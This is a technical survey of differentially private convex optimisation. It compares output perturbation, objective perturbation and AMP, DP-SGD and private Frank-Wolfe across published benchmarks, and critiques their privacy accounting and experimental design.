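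Output perturbation was more accurate than both baselines in every test, by up to four times with public tuning and 3.5 times with private tuning. These ratios must come from MNIST, since a baseline with a quarter of the winner's accuracy on a two-class dataset would do worse than guessing. The largest advantage was sixfold, for the SVM on MNIST. On Protein, the better baseline nearly matched output perturbation. On Covertype, output perturbation nearly matched the noiseless model at ε of about 0.05, while the better baseline did so only above ε = 0.4.

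A smaller test shows how the sensitivity bound affects accuracy in the convex case, where the noise was correct. On MNIST at ε = 4 with a batch size of 1, accuracy fell from 71% after one pass to 45% after twenty, because the formula increases the average length of the noise vector for each digit from about 1 to about 20. Raising the batch size to 10 cut the noise tenfold and restored accuracy after twenty passes to 71%.

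### How the baselines set their noise

The first baseline was *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates* (Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate, 2013), which adds enough noise to each batch gradient to make that step private on its own. Batches within one pass do not overlap, so each record affects only one step, and the whole pass uses no more of the privacy budget than a single step. Replacing a record changes a batch's average gradient by at most 2/b, and masking that change under pure differential privacy requires a noise vector of average length 2d/(bε). With d = 50 features, batches of b = 50 records and ε = 0.1, the average noise length is 20, while the gradient's length is at most 1. The original algorithm made only one pass. Wu and colleagues extended it to several, which requires still more noise per step.

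The second baseline, from *Private Empirical Risk Minimization, Revisited* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014), is closer to modern DP-SGD because it samples records at random, which lets it add less noise. The published version needed on the order of m² steps. Wu and colleagues cut this to km steps and recalculated the noise for the shorter run, which made it a stronger competitor than the original stopped early.

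Wu and colleagues calculated the noise for private SGD with strong composition, not with the moments accountant, although their paper cites Abadi and colleagues, who had published the accountant the year before. The formulas divide δ among all the steps, find the ε allowed for each step, and then adjust for the sampling. For m = 50,000, ten passes with batches of 50, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/m², the formulas, extended to batches, give a noise standard deviation of about 124 per coordinate on the sum of 50 gradients. Rényi accounting gives about 7 for the same run, assuming Poisson sampling and the same sensitivity of 1.

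With 50 features, strong composition then makes the noise in the averaged gradient about 18 times as long as the longest possible gradient, while Rényi accounting makes it about equal in length. Step sizes may also have widened the gap, because the experiments set them from theory for every algorithm instead of tuning them.

The 2017 results therefore show that adding noise once, to the trained model, gave better accuracy than adding it at each of thousands of steps when the privacy accounting for those steps was loose. They don't show that output perturbation is more accurate than DP-SGD at the same budget, and in a 2019 rerun with the moments accountant the two methods had similar accuracy. The lasting result is the sensitivity bound, which made output perturbation usable with an optimiser that stops early.

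### Later versions of both methods

Better privacy accounting helped DP-SGD in a second way. Under composition, the bound on noisy SGD's privacy loss grows with every pass over the data, while the bound for output perturbation with a strongly convex loss function stays constant. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, Ye and Shokri (2022) proved that noisy SGD's privacy loss also levels off if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and only the final weights are released. Regularised logistic regression has such a loss function. The improvement over composition is largest when training converges slowly, because composition over a few passes already gives a fairly small privacy loss.

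Output perturbation also improved when Chen and colleagues computed the sensitivity numerically, step by step. This gives a tighter bound than a closed formula, which loosens with each inequality used to derive it. They also used the random shuffling of the data. A changed record affects the final model most when it falls in the last batch, because no later step shrinks its effect, but a random shuffle puts it there only some of the time. With Rényi accounting, this let them add less noise, and their method outperformed earlier private algorithms in their experiments.

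Output perturbation can also be used to train across many devices. In *Private Blind Model Averaging* (Kirschte, Meiser and colleagues, 2022), each user trains a model locally, adds noise to it and sends it once for secure averaging, whereas gradient methods need a round of communication at every step. The paper also derives the sensitivity for softmax regression, which covers all classes with a single model, so the privacy budget doesn't have to be split as it was among the ten MNIST classifiers. The method's accuracy nearly matched that of a gradient-averaging baseline on the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10, but not on two datasets with many more classes.

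Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds*, separated the privacy analysis from the optimiser. They start from the sensitivity of the exact minimiser, so any non-private method that gets close enough to the minimiser can be used. If the optimiser stops within a distance a of the minimiser, the sensitivity rises by at most 2a.

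Training is faster because accelerated methods can be used. Their number of steps grows with the square root of the condition number β/γ, while the number for plain gradient descent grows with the condition number itself. For logistic regression with λ = 0.001, the condition number is about 251 and its square root is about 16. The paper also uses a Gaussian noise formula that is valid for every ε.

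The bounds require a convex loss with gradients of length at most L and a minimiser within a known distance R of the origin. Smoothness and strong convexity are optional but improve the bounds. If the loss is not strongly convex, a regulariser must be added first, because changing one record can make the minimiser jump.

The theory also covers objectives that are not averages over records, such as the largest loss on any record. These can need far more noise, because one record may change the gradient of the whole objective by 2L instead of 2L/m. The general sensitivity bound is therefore 2L/γ, which does not shrink with more data. With L = 1 and γ = 0.001, the bound is 2,000, compared with 0.04 for an average over 50,000 records.

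## A benchmark on 13 datasets (Iyengar and colleagues, 2019)

The privacy proof for objective perturbation covers only the exact minimiser of the training objective, a limitation that Wu and colleagues removed from output perturbation. *Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (Iyengar, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a variant called Approximate Minima Perturbation (AMP), which remains private when the optimiser stops early. It also compared AMP with DP-SGD, output perturbation and a fourth method, private Frank-Wolfe, on nine public datasets and four from the ride-hailing company Uber. No earlier study had tested up-to-date versions of all three main methods side by side. AMP was the most accurate on most of the datasets, but it led clearly only where every private model was far less accurate than the non-private one.

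### Why stopping early breaks the proof

The proof for objective perturbation recovers the noise vector b from the released weights, which works only if the weights are the exact minimiser. An optimiser that stops early leaves a residual gradient that depends on the records, the noise and the optimiser's path, so the weights no longer determine b in the same way.

Stopping early does not always leak information. One gradient step from zero, for example, releases a noisy gradient, which is itself private. But Watkins and Arora (2026) show in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* that stopping early can also remove all protection. Their extreme example uses a loss that is linear in the weights, so that J(w) = g·w + (λ/2)‖w‖², where the vector g depends on the records. Adding a noise term z·w moves the minimiser to −(g + z)/λ. If the optimiser starts at z/λ and takes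 one gradient step of size 1/(2λ), it stops halfway to the minimiser, at −g/(2λ). The noise cancels, so g can be recovered exactly from the weights. An optimiser would not normally start from the secret noise, but a privacy proof for every early stop would have to cover this case.

### How AMP works

AMP splits ε into ε₁ + ε₂ and δ into δ₁ + δ₂. ε₁ and δ₁ protect the exact minimiser, while ε₂ and δ₂ protect the error of the optimiser. The steps below use the averaged notation and assume replace-one neighbours and a GLM.

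1. Choose ε₃ below ε₁, with ε₁ − ε₃ less than 1, and set λ to at least 2β/(n(ε₁ − ε₃)).
2. Draw a vector b whose coordinates are Gaussian with standard deviation 2L(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ₁)))/ε₃.
3. Run any optimiser on J(w) + (b·w)/n until the length of the gradient is at most a preset threshold γ.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (γ/λ)(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ₂)))/ε₂ to each weight, and release the result.

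The objective's curvature is at least λ in every direction, so when the gradient's norm is at most γ, the weights are within γ/λ of the exact minimiser. The output is therefore the exact minimiser, which is already (ε₁, δ₁)-private, plus a small error and the Gaussian noise that hides it. With γ = 0, AMP reduces to ordinary objective perturbation.

The noise in step 4 is too small by a factor of two. The error vectors under two neighbouring datasets can point in opposite directions, so their difference can be as long as 2γ/λ, which is the value Redberg and colleagues use. This mistake has almost no effect on accuracy, because the experiments reached γ = 1/n². On Adult at ε = 0.1, with the preset values described below and β = 1, the noise in step 4 is about 0.0008 per weight, or 0.0015 after the correction. By comparison, the noise in the objective moves a weight by about 0.55 in a direction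 where the data add no curvature.

Iyengar and colleagues presented the guarantee as valid for any smooth convex loss, but Redberg and colleagues later found that, for losses other than GLMs, it weakens as the number of features grows. Both losses in the benchmark are GLMs. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (2019) contains a similar repair, which splits the privacy budget evenly between the minimiser and the error and needs on the order of n log n gradient evaluations.

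AMP leaves four quantities to choose: L, ε₂, δ₂ and ε₃. Iyengar and colleagues also tested a version with preset values, which needs no tuning on private data. It clips each record's features to length L = 1 and gives 1% of ε and δ to step 4. For datasets with many more records than features, it sets

ε₃ = ε₁ · max{min(0.887 + 0.019/ε₁^0.373, 0.99), 1 − 0.99/ε₁}.

At ε = 0.1, this gives about 93% of ε₁ to the noise in the objective and leaves the rest to limit the regularisation. For datasets with about as many features as records, the noise's share is 97%, unless ε₁ is so large that step 1 requires more. Iyengar and colleagues derived these shares from only two synthetic datasets, but they picked L = 1 by looking at all the datasets, so that choice used a little information from the private records.

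### The experiments

Five of the public datasets have many more records than features, from 10,000 records with 20 features to 581,012 records with 54. The other four have between 5,000 and 47,236 features and at most 72,309 records. The Uber datasets, each of which had been used to train a model in production, have 4 to 19 million records and 20 to 294 features. Iyengar and colleagues trained logistic regression and a Huber SVM on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. They varied ε from 0.01 to 10, set δ = 1/n², and averaged ten runs per setting.

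For each method and each ε, Iyengar and colleagues reported the hyperparameters with the best mean accuracy on the test set. The stated ε does not include the privacy loss from this search, which Redberg and colleagues later counted. The published grid was also larger for some methods, with 80 combinations for AMP and at least 240 for DP-SGD, which needs a learning rate, a number of steps, a batch size and a clipping threshold. When Iyengar and colleagues chose hyperparameters by training accuracy instead, the results looked identical, so overfitting to the test set is unlikely to have affected the ranking.

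This benchmark was much fairer to DP-SGD than the 2017 comparison. The noise added to the average gradient had standard deviation 4L√(T ln(1/δ))/(nε) for T steps, a closed formula based on the moments accountant. For the earlier example of 100 full-gradient steps on 10,000 records at ε = 0.5, this gives 0.027 per coordinate, about twice the 0.014 that the exact Gaussian relation requires. AMP's formula is also loose. At the same ε and δ, it sets the noise in the objective to 11.6 times the sensitivity, when the exact relation requires 7.0. Since the two methods had similar amounts of excess noise, loose accounting probably does not explain the difference between them.

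The output perturbation runs used both of Wu and colleagues' algorithms, one for convex losses with a constant step size and one for strongly convex losses. The published pseudocode for the strongly convex version sets the sensitivity to 2L/(λn), without the mistaken division by the batch size.

### Does AMP generally win?

The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression, in per cent, at ε = 0.1 for every dataset except Covertype and MNIST, which have seven and ten classes and are at ε = 1. For these two, Iyengar and colleagues trained one binary classifier per class and split the budget equally, so each MNIST classifier had ε = 0.1 and each Covertype classifier had about 0.14. (In plain-text copies of the paper, the budget for these two reads as 15 or 18 because a footnote mark follows the 1.) The second column gives the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. Iyengar and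 colleagues did not publish label counts for their synthetic and Uber data.

| Dataset | Most common label | Non-private | AMP | AMP, preset | DP-SGD | Output, convex | Output, strongly convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-L | – | 94.9 | 83.1 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 76.4 |
| Adult | 75 | 84.8 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| KDDCup99 | 81 | 99.1 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
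| Covertype (ε = 1) | 49 | 71.2 | 64.3 | 63.5 | 65.0 | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| MNIST (ε = 1) | 11 | 91.5 | 71.9 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Synthetic-H | – | 95.8 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 52.0 |
| Gisette | 50 | 96.6 | 62.8 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 61.3 |
| Real-sim | 69 | 93.3 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| RCV1 | 53 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 59.9 | 55.1 | 58.9 | 56.2 |
| Uber 1 | – | 75.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
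| Uber 2 | – | 72.2 | 70.4 | 70.1 | 69.8 | 69.5 | 68.9 |
| Uber 3 | – | 73.6 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| Uber 4 | – | 82.1 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 81.3 |

Tuned AMP was the most accurate method in the table on eight datasets, tied for first on two and lost on three, so the claim that it generally wins is fair by number of datasets. The claim that it was consistently better on four of the five public datasets with few features, and on all four with many, is too strong at these budgets, where it led on three datasets in each group.

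The margins are mostly small. On Adult, AMP beat DP-SGD by 0.6 percentage points, or about 54 of the 9,044 test records. AMP closed about 40% of the accuracy gap between always answering "no" and the non-private model, and DP-SGD closed about a third.

The large margins came on data with many features, where none of the private models did well. On Real-sim, AMP beat DP-SGD by 6.8 points. But 69% of the Real-sim records share one label, and DP-SGD and both versions of output perturbation did worse than a classifier that always predicts that label. AMP beat that classifier by only four points. On RCV1, AMP led DP-SGD by 9.1 points, and DP-SGD was two points more accurate than always predicting the most common label. On Synthetic-H, all the private methods in the table scored between 51% and 54%, against 95.8% for the non-private model.

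The preset version of AMP gives a stricter test because its stated ε covers nearly all its use of the data. Compared with DP-SGD, whose tuning was not counted toward its ε, preset AMP was more accurate on five datasets, tied on three and less accurate on five. It stayed within 1.5 points of tuned AMP on every public dataset with few features except Synthetic-L, but fell 3.1 points behind on Gisette and 4.3 on RCV1. Iyengar and colleagues conclude that tuning AMP brings little, which holds best when records greatly outnumber features.

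On the Uber data the methods had nearly the same accuracy, because the noise needed in the average gradient at a given ε is inversely proportional to the number of training records. A training set of 14 million records needs about 400 times less noise than Adult does. On the first Uber dataset every method scored 75.3%, as did the non-private model, which would happen if the models gave nearly every record the same label. Preset AMP reached 75.34% there, against 75.33% without privacy, and Iyengar and colleagues suggest that the noise may act as regularisation. The difference is about 80 records in a test set of 800,000, well within sampling error.

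The benchmark also overturns the 2017 ranking by Wu and colleagues, who reported a fourfold advantage for output perturbation. With the moments accountant, DP-SGD was more accurate than the convex version of output perturbation on seven datasets and less accurate on five, and most of the gaps were about a point or less. The strongly convex version of output perturbation came last on 11 of the 13 datasets.

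Results for the Huber SVM were similar. AMP scored 79.6% on Adult, against 79.0% for DP-SGD, and led by 5.1 points on MNIST. It was less accurate than the convex version of output perturbation on Gisette (69.9% against 70.6%) and less accurate than DP-SGD on the fourth Uber dataset. However, Yu and colleagues concluded in the same year that DP-SGD was better.

### Where private Frank-Wolfe wins

Private Frank-Wolfe trains a linear model under the constraint that the absolute values of its weights sum to at most C. The corners of the allowed region are the models that use a single feature, with weight C or −C. Each step works as follows.

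1. Score every corner by how quickly the loss would fall if the weights moved towards it.
2. Add Laplace noise to the scores.
3. Move the weights part of the way towards the corner with the best noisy score.

Private Frank-Wolfe starts from a single corner and adds at most one feature to the model per step. The noise in its scores depends on the largest single feature value in a record, whereas the other methods scale their noise to the Euclidean length of the whole record. A record with 5,000 features of size 1 has a length of about 71, and clipping it to length 1 shrinks every feature to 0.014. Private Frank-Wolfe can use the same record without clipping it.

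Private Frank-Wolfe suits data in which only a few features are informative. On Synthetic-H, where ten of the 5,000 features are important, it reached 57.6%, against 53.2% for AMP. With the Huber SVM, it beat AMP on RCV1, by 75.8% to 74.5%, and tied with it on Real-sim. But it was the least accurate method for logistic regression on Gisette, at 58.3%, and on Adult, at 76.9%. It has no version with preset hyperparameters, and Iyengar and colleagues warn that poor choices can greatly reduce its accuracy.

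*Sparse Private LASSO Logistic Regression* (2023) later proved that the method's error bound, originally for linear regression, also holds for logistic regression, and found that private versions of such models can lose their sparsity. *Scaling Up Differentially Private LASSO Regularized Logistic Regression via Faster Frank-Wolfe Iterations* (2023) made the algorithm 10 to 2,200 times faster by exploiting zeros in the data, and ran it on one machine for problems with up to 20 million features.

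### Later changes to the mechanism

Three later papers change the noise in AMP or in objective perturbation. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (December 2025) reports the most striking accuracies. It replaces the Gaussian noise vector, whose length varies little between draws when d is large, with a vector in a random direction whose length is a scale factor times the absolute value of a single standard normal draw. With many features and δ = 10⁻⁵, the new vector's average squared length is about 1/127 of the classical Gaussian value. At ε = 0.1, preset AMP with this noise reached 87.0% accuracy on Synthetic-H and 87.3% on RCV1, compared with 51.4% and 59.9% for the Gaussian version in 2019.

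The privacy guarantee behind these figures does not hold. With 5,000 features and ε = 0.1, the paper's formula adds noise whose standard deviation, along the line between the noiseless results for two neighbouring datasets, is about 4.3 times the sensitivity. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 31 times the sensitivity to meet this budget at δ = 10⁻⁵. An observer who knows the two noiseless results, and picks whichever is nearer to the released vector along that line, is right about 62% of the time. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 with a negligible δ allows at most 52.5%. The reported gains therefore come from adding too little noise for the stated budget.

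Cortild and Cartis's quadratic version of objective perturbation handles inexact solutions much like AMP, by adding Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the optimiser's error. Their experiments omit this final noise. They also use only small synthetic regression problems, with 300 or 400 records and up to 100 features, so they do not show how the method would rank on the 2019 datasets.

The stable loss they report is also less impressive than it looks, because the random quadratic penalty holds the weights close to the public reference point, which was zero. The loss therefore hardly depends on how large a region the weights may occupy. In the test with 70 features and ε = 0.5, their privacy condition requires the penalty to add a curvature of at least 112,000 in every direction, while the data can contribute at most 7,500 on average. The method would also be hard to scale up, because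 it draws a random d × d matrix, which would have 2.2 billion entries for RCV1.

Watkins and Arora remove the output noise. They run gradient descent from zero on the perturbed objective for a fixed number of steps, N, and treat the final weights as a function of the noise vector. If N is large enough, this function has a smooth inverse over nearly all of the noise distribution, so the weights again determine the noise that produced them and the classical proof can proceed. The extra privacy loss from stopping at step N shrinks geometrically as N grows, so the guarantee approaches that of the exact minimiser.

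Their worked example is logistic regression with a million records, 10,000 features and λ = 0.01. The noise has a standard deviation of five times the gradient sensitivity. Their main theorem requires at least 1,319 steps, each a full pass over the data, and gives δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ at ε = 1. A finer calculation shows that δ is below 10⁻⁷ after 519 steps.

The theorem is narrower than AMP's guarantee. It covers only regularised GLMs whose second derivative changes smoothly, which excludes the Huber SVM, and only plain gradient descent from a fixed public starting point. AMP works with any optimiser, and Iyengar and colleagues used quasi-Newton methods, which approximate the curvature of the objective to converge faster. Watkins and Arora ran no accuracy experiments, and any improvement would be small because preset AMP allocates only 1% of ε to the output noise that they eliminate.

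## The case for DP-SGD on convex problems (Yu and colleagues, 2019)

In 2019, Iyengar and colleagues ranked AMP first. *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found instead that its gradient methods beat AMP and output perturbation on four of the same datasets, by up to 17 percentage points. Yu and colleagues proposed that this is because the error of DP-SGD depends on the average curvature of the training objective, while the error of the other methods depends on the minimum curvature. This explanation is only partly right, and some of the accuracy gap comes from the design of the experiments.

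### Worst-case rates

Theorists measure a private method by its excess training loss, the expected gap between the loss of the released weights and the lowest possible loss. In 2014, Bassily and colleagues scaled the problem so that L = 1 and the weights lie in a region of diameter one. They showed that, for convex losses, no (ε, δ)-private method can guarantee an excess loss below the order of √d/(nε), and that noisy SGD reaches that order up to logarithms.

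Linear losses explain the rate, and the proof of the 2014 lower bound uses them. Minimising a linear loss amounts to estimating the average of n vectors. Hiding one record takes noise of order 1/(nε) in each coordinate, so the noise vector has length of order √d/(nε), and the loss rises in proportion to that length. For strongly convex losses, the optimal rate is the square of this, d/(n²ε²).

The table gives the upper bounds that Yu and colleagues compiled, without constants or the dependence on δ. μ is the minimum curvature, β is the smoothness, and ν is the "expected curvature" explained below. Their own bounds are the smaller of the two entries in each row. The last column shows the convex rate for logistic regression on Adult at ε = 0.1, with 36,176 training records, 104 features and every omitted constant set to one.

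| Method | Convex | With curvature | Convex rate, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective perturbation | √d/(nε) | d/(μn²ε²) | 0.003 |
| Output perturbation | (√(βd)/(nε))^(2/3) | βd/(μ²n²ε²) | 0.013 |
| DP-SGD, Bassily and colleagues | √d·ln^1.5(n)/(nε) | d·ln²(n)/(μn²ε²) | 0.096 |
| DP-SGD, Yu and colleagues | √d·ln(n)/(nε) | d·ln(n)/(νn²ε²) | 0.030 |
| DP-GD, Yu and colleagues | √d/(nε) | βd·ln(n)/(ν²n²ε²) | 0.003 |

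DP-GD is the version of DP-SGD that uses every record at every step. A literal reading of the last column puts DP-SGD well behind both other methods, but Yu and colleagues measured the opposite.

The missing constants are large enough to change the ranking in the column. Watkins and Arora give the constants for objective perturbation, and with δ = 1/n² the factor in front of √d/(nε) is about 75. That turns 0.003 into 0.21, while a classifier with all weights at zero has a loss of only 0.69. Doubling a method's noise does not change its rate. In the first section's example, strong composition required about eight times as much noise as the exact Gaussian relation, yet both give the same rate up to logarithms.

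The rates also describe the worst-case dataset, and the DP-SGD rate is for a different algorithm from the one used in practice. For positive ν, the DP-SGD theorem assumes n²ε² steps on one record each, which is 13 million steps for Adult at ε = 0.1. The experiments used at most 800 steps on large batches.

### Average instead of minimum curvature

In the standard analysis of gradient descent with step size η, each step multiplies the distance to the minimiser by about 1 − ημ, so training takes on the order of ln(n)/(ημ) steps. A small μ increases a private method's error in two ways. Training takes more steps, which requires more noise in each one, and the weaker contraction lets more of that noise accumulate. This is why the older bounds for gradient descent contain 1/μ².

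Yu and colleagues replaced μ with ν. Let w* be the minimiser of the training loss F, and let w̃ be a weight vector w after Gaussian noise has displaced it. The loss has expected curvature ν if, for every w,

E[∇F(w̃)·(w̃ − w*)] ≥ ν · E‖w̃ − w*‖².

Gaussian noise pushes the weights equally in all directions, so on average it meets the average curvature. For linear regression the effect has an exact formula. Suppose w lies at distance r from w* along the flattest direction, the noise has a typical length s, and the average curvature is a. The largest ν that works at that w is

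(a·s² + μ·r²)/(s² + r²),

which is close to a when the noise is long and close to μ when it is short.

The two curvatures can differ enormously. Yu and colleagues measured them for linear regression on four small datasets:

| Dataset | Minimum curvature | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate Admission | 6.68 × 10⁻³ | 0.40 |
| Sonar | 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.19 |
| Boston Housing | 3.44 × 10⁻³ | 0.34 |
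| Swedish Motor | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.24 |

On Swedish Motor, the average curvature is about 26,000 times the minimum. Yu and colleagues' theorem for DP-GD sets the number of steps to 2 ln(n)/(ην). With 10,000 records and η = 1, that is 77 steps if ν is the average curvature, 0.24, and two million if ν is the minimum.

However, the definition requires one ν to hold for every w, which removes much of the gain. Moving w far along the flattest direction brings the formula down to μ, so ν equals μ for linear regression with unlimited weights. With Swedish Motor's curvatures, ν is 0.12 if the noise is as long as the distance to the minimiser, 0.0024 if it is a tenth as long, and 0.00003 if it is a hundredth as long. Yu and colleagues plotted ν for noise with a standard deviation of up to 1, where ν nearly reaches the average. A 50-step run of DP-GD on Adult at ε = 0.1 needs a standard deviation of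 only about 0.025.

Accumulated noise also differs between directions, because gradient steps shrink it in steep directions but barely do so in flat ones. Suppose a loss has curvature 0.48 in one direction and 0.00001 in another, and we run 100 steps with η = 1 and noise variance σ². Setting ν to the average curvature, 0.24, would cap the squared distance from the minimiser at 8.3σ². The true value is about 101σ², nearly all of it in the flat direction. But that direction hardly affects the loss, so the excess training loss is only 0.33σ². Yu and colleagues were therefore right that the minimum curvature badly overstates the error of gradient methods, but the loss has to be summed over the directions rather than calculated from the average curvature.

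### Can objective perturbation use the curvature too?

Yu and colleagues argued that only gradient perturbation can benefit from the curvature of the data, because the other methods add no noise during training. This is correct for output perturbation, whose noise depends on λ and not on the curvature, but wrong for objective perturbation. In objective perturbation, the random term moves the minimiser by the noise multiplied by the inverse curvature matrix, which Watkins and Arora derive as the exact derivative of the minimiser with respect to the noise.

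Let τ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient. Objective perturbation raises the loss by about τ²/(2h) in a direction with curvature h. The usual bound, dτ²/(2μ), uses the minimum curvature μ for all d directions. The actual error depends on the average of 1/h, so steep directions add little to it, but a few very flat ones can account for most of it.

Gradient descent limits the noise in flat directions by stopping early. In the example with n = 10,000, ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and replace-one neighbours, a single Gaussian release of the averaged gradient needs τ = 0.0014, and 100 steps need 0.014 each. In the later analysis by Redberg and colleagues, objective perturbation needs close to the noise of a single release, so the table uses 0.0014 for it. The table shows increases in training loss, with η = 1 and a starting point one unit from the minimiser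 in each direction.

| Source of error | Curvature 0.1 | Curvature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective perturbation, noise | 0.00001 | 0.00098 |
| DP-GD, noise | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| DP-GD, unfinished training | 0 | 0.00041 |

Compared with objective perturbation, DP-GD has five times the noise error in the steep direction but about a hundredth of it in the flat direction. However, DP-GD covers only a tenth of the distance to the minimiser along the flat direction. DP-GD has the lower total error here, but objective perturbation would do better if the minimiser were more than about 1.5 units away in the flat direction. The ranking depends on whether the useful signal lies in flat directions, which a worst-case bound cannot show.

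### The experiments

Yu and colleagues trained logistic regression on Adult, Real-sim and RCV1 at ε = 0.1, and softmax regression, a single model for all ten digits, on MNIST at ε = 1. They set δ = 1/n², trained on 80% of each dataset and averaged 20 runs. They clipped gradients at 1, or 0.5 for the two datasets with many features, and used Rényi accounting. They searched over 50, 200 and 800 steps and three learning rates. DP-SGD drew batches of about a tenth of the data and halved its learning rate midway through training.

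The baselines were AMP and the output perturbation method of Wu and colleagues, with the code and hyperparameters from Iyengar and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows percentage accuracy on the held-out records and includes some results from that benchmark for comparison.

| Method | Adult | MNIST | Real-sim | RCV1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 84.8 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| DP-GD | 80.9 | 88.6 | 76.1 | 74.9 |
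| DP-SGD | 80.4 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| DP-SGD, Iyengar and colleagues | 78.5 | 68.6 | 66.3 | 55.1 |
| AMP | 79.3 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 |
| Output perturbation | 77.4 | 69.4 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Output perturbation, Iyengar and colleagues | 77.4 | 68.0 | 66.1 | 58.9 |

The ranking changed because DP-SGD improved by 2 to 19 points, while AMP scored within 0.3 points of its earlier results. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to their tighter accounting and the falling learning rate. The falling learning rate can't be essential, since DP-GD beat DP-SGD on every dataset and they describe no such schedule for it.

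Accounting matters more, and Yu and colleagues tightened it for gradient descent but not for AMP. On Adult at ε = 0.1, full-batch gradient descent under Rényi accounting with the standard conversion adds about 1.3 times the noise that the exact Gaussian relation requires, compared with about 1.8 times for DP-SGD in the earlier benchmark. AMP kept its original analysis and adds about 1.6 times the required noise. DP-GD's lead over AMP on Adult is 1.6 points, which is small enough for the difference in accounting to matter.

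The definition of neighbours may add to the imbalance. Yu and colleagues define privacy for replace-one neighbours, but the moments accountant they used for DP-SGD assumes add/remove neighbours, and they do not say whether they doubled the sensitivity. If they did not, their DP-SGD runs had half the noise needed for a comparison with AMP. Their formula for DP-GD does include the doubling.

The 17-point gap on MNIST comes mostly from the difference in models. AMP and output perturbation again split the budget among ten classifiers, while the gradient methods used the whole ε = 1 on one softmax model. Splitting ε evenly multiplies the noise by about ten. Accounting for the ten classifiers as a sequence of Gaussian releases would multiply it by only about √10, or 3.2, without changing the methods. Yu and colleagues say that the baselines could not train a softmax model directly because they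 need to know its smoothness in advance. Kirschte and colleagues removed this obstacle for output perturbation in 2022.

The results on the two datasets with many features are harder to dismiss. DP-GD led AMP by 3 points on Real-sim and by 10 on RCV1. The loss on these datasets is flat in nearly every direction, so stopping early should help most there. But output perturbation also scored 7 to 8 points higher on them than in the earlier benchmark, supposedly with the same code and settings, and Yu and colleagues do not explain why. Something besides the choice of method must have differed between the two studies.

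Neither study counted its hyperparameter search against the privacy budget. Yu and colleagues also ran experiments on three more datasets from the earlier benchmark but left out the results for lack of space. By elimination, these datasets are KDDCup99, Covertype and Gisette, and DP-SGD had already beaten AMP on the first two.

### Releasing only the last iterate

The privacy analysis in these experiments covers every noisy gradient, so the required noise grows with the number of steps. Altschuler and Talwar proved in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) that the privacy loss stops growing if the algorithm releases only its final weights, the loss is convex and smooth, and each step projects the weights back into a bounded region.

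1. Consider two runs on neighbouring datasets, and look only at the last k steps. Whatever happened before, the two weight vectors are at most D apart.
2. In each of the last k steps, the averaged gradients differ by at most 2L/n. Hiding these differences costs a privacy loss proportional to k(2L/n)².
3. The noise in the same k steps must also hide the initial gap. Covering D/k of it per step costs a loss proportional to D²/(kη²).
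4. Convexity and smoothness guarantee that a gradient step never widens the gap, so the two costs simply add up. Their sum is smallest at k = nD/(2ηL).

Steps before the last k add no privacy loss. Altschuler and Talwar also proved a lower bound that matches up to a constant factor, by comparing two random walks on an interval, one of which drifts slightly to the right.

The plateau starts far beyond the length of the runs in the comparisons. For Adult with η = 1 and D = 10, k is about 180,000 steps, while Yu and colleagues took at most 800. Regularisation brings the plateau forward. Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, found the exact privacy loss of full-batch noisy gradient descent on smooth, strongly convex losses. With c = 1 − ηλ and a small enough step size, T steps cost as much as

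[(1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T)] · [(1 + c)/(1 − c)]

steps under ordinary composition. At the λ of 0.0001 that Yu and colleagues used, with η = 1, 800 steps cost as much as 799.6, so the exact analysis would not have changed their results. At λ = 0.01 they cost as much as 199, which halves the noise. But regularisation that strong raises the non-private error on Adult from about 15% to 23%.

Training for longer improves accuracy slightly. Bok and colleagues trained regularised logistic regression on MNIST, using noisy batches in a fixed order and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table compares their ε with the best earlier Rényi bound for the same runs.

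| Passes over the data | Earlier ε | New ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.82 | 4.34 | 90.12% |
| 100 | 7.61 | 5.60 | 90.94% |
| 200 | 9.88 | 7.58 | 91.37% |

The new analysis thus allows 100 passes with slightly less privacy budget than 50 needed before, which adds 0.8 points of accuracy, and 200 passes with the budget that 100 needed before, which adds 0.4. Ordinary composition gives an ε as high as 30.5 for 50 passes only because a fixed batch order gets no benefit from random sampling. DP-SGD with randomly sampled batches starts from a much lower ε, so it has less to gain.

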